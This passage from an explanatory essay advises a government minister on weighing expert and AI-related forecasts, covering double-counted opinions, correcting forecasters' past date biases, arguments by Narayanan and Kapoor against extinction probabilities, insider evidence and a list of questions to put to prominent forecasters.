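The choice of weights often doesn't affect the decision. Whichever row of the table the minister uses, a precaution that is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 10% should be taken, and one that is worthwhile only above 50% should not. The weights would change the decision only if the threshold were between about 20% and 40%.

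### Counting the same opinion twice

The calculation assumes that the three sources reached their views independently, but members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel read the same interviews as the minister. Some of them cited Hassabis when explaining their forecasts about Millennium Prize problems.

Suppose each panel member gave one fifth of the weight to the famous researcher's 80% before answering. By the log-odds formula, the panel would have said about 15% without the researcher's influence. Adding the researcher's forecast to the panel's 25% therefore counts that opinion twice. Using 15% for the panel instead lowers the equally weighted result from 38% to 33% and the other weighted result from 30% to 25%. The simplest remedy is to ask for the panel's forecasts before the researcher speaks, or to give the researcher less weight afterwards.

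AI forecasters have a similar problem with market prices. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model had seen. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. A minister who averages a market price with the forecast of an AI that has seen that price may be counting the price twice.

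Agreement between advisers is stronger evidence when they have different reasons for their forecasts. If three advisers each say 70% because of different facts, the combined evidence may justify a forecast above 70%, in which case any average of the three would be too cautious.

### Correcting someone's past dates

Advisers can also correct for a consistent bias in a person's dates. Suppose a chief executive predicted when three things would happen, and they took 1.5, two and three times as long as forecast. The geometric mean of those ratios is about 2.1, so a new forecast of three years would become about six. With only three cases, all from the same few years, it would be safer to apply only part of the correction. For example, multiplying by the square root of 2.1 instead gives a little over four years.

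The list has to include predictions that still haven't come true, with each delay counted as at least its current length, because leaving them out understates how late the person's predictions tend to be. The correction also assumes that the bias will last, but Cotra's errors on benchmarks changed direction within a year. For a researcher with no record, the gap of roughly a decade between public statements and survey answers is too uncertain for the minister to rely on.

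### Whether governments should use these forecasts at all

Famous forecasters' incentives, and the evidence that prominent people tend to be more overconfident, justify pulling their extreme probabilities towards the middle. Some people think the minister should go further and discount famous forecasters heavily on the same grounds, but the evidence that they are less accurate is too weak to justify ignoring them.

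Others argue for listening to insiders above all. Sarma and colleagues write that companies hold the best evidence on how far AI is speeding up AI research, such as productivity figures and records of code changes. Under some scenarios, capabilities could advance quickly inside a laboratory before outsiders noticed, and anyone who relied only on public forecasters would find out late. But insiders report this evidence themselves and have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies share the data with regulators or independent evaluators, which would let the minister use inside knowledge without having to trust the chief executive's conclusions.

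Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to disregard numerical forecasts of human extinction from AI, whoever makes them. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of good judgment. Insurers have past cases for car accidents, and astronomers have both data and physics for asteroids. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither past cases nor a reliable theory, so their estimates vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the risk by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while the median superforecaster said 0.38%.

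They also argue that no track record could show who is good at judging very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, but the second never gives a forecast below 1%. They estimate that the Brier score would need about a trillion forecasts to reliably show that the first is better. But they assume that the two forecast different events. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and a rough calculation gives about 80,000 forecasts, or about 800 if every event has a chance below 1%. The greater difficulty is that no set of 800 rare events resembles human extinction, so their point about the lack of similar cases still stands.

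Their last argument is that, in a democracy, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. A forecaster's opinion isn't such a reason, even if the forecaster has an excellent record.

One reader replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against acting. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast with no track record to support it. The reply is persuasive because a government that refuses to name a probability still has to decide whether to act, and doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is small or the remedy is costly or ineffective.

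There is more agreement about nearer events. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has forecast AI milestones well will probably do so again, and they think such forecasts can inform policy. They object mainly to vague or watered-down targets. When they wrote, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate, but the question tested only exam performance in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought meant little for policy.

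A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive is harder to assess than a forecast of a benchmark score, but easier than a forecast of extinction. Forecasters have trends to extend and milestones to check, but no resolved cases, and their short-run accuracy hasn't yet shown whose long-run view is right. Sarma and colleagues recommend using such forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios, by preparing for several plausible futures and agreeing in advance what would trigger a change of plan. One trigger they suggest is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. The minister could then act on a famous researcher's early date in stages, delaying the expensive steps until there is evidence for it.

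### Evidence instead of numbers

The minister should weigh a forecast separately from the evidence behind it. Suppose the minister gives the forecast a 20% chance of coming true, or odds of 1 to 4, and an insider shows independent evaluators an unpublished test result. If that result is three times as likely when the forecast is right as when it's wrong, the odds rise to 3 to 4, or about 43%. If the insider only repeats a confident prediction that he would have made whether or not it was right, the odds don't change.

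Advisers can also check which parts of an argument fall within the researcher's expertise. Hinton's expertise covered how well AI might learn to read scans, for example, but not how many radiologists hospitals would need.

A single probability can also hide how much evidence is behind it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is one in three, but the true chance could be as low as one in six if the hidden sides are all blank, or as high as four in six if they all have stars. Lohn recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for and against an outcome. Two researchers who both say 25% might answer very differently, and the one who admits to knowing little should probably change their number more when new evidence appears.

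A minister who meets a prominent forecaster could ask:

- What exactly would have to happen, by what date, for you to be right, and who would decide?
- What probability do you give it, and what did you say a year ago?
- Where can my staff find your earlier forecasts, including the ones that failed?
- How strong is the evidence for this, and how strong is the evidence against it?
- What have you seen that the public hasn't, and will you let independent evaluators check it?
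- Which parts of the forecast depend on things outside your field, such as regulation or how hospitals work?
- Whose forecasts had you read before you settled on yours?
- What do you or your organisation gain if I believe you?
- What result in the next twelve months would make you move your date back?
- If you turn out to be ten years too early, which of the steps you are recommending would we regret?
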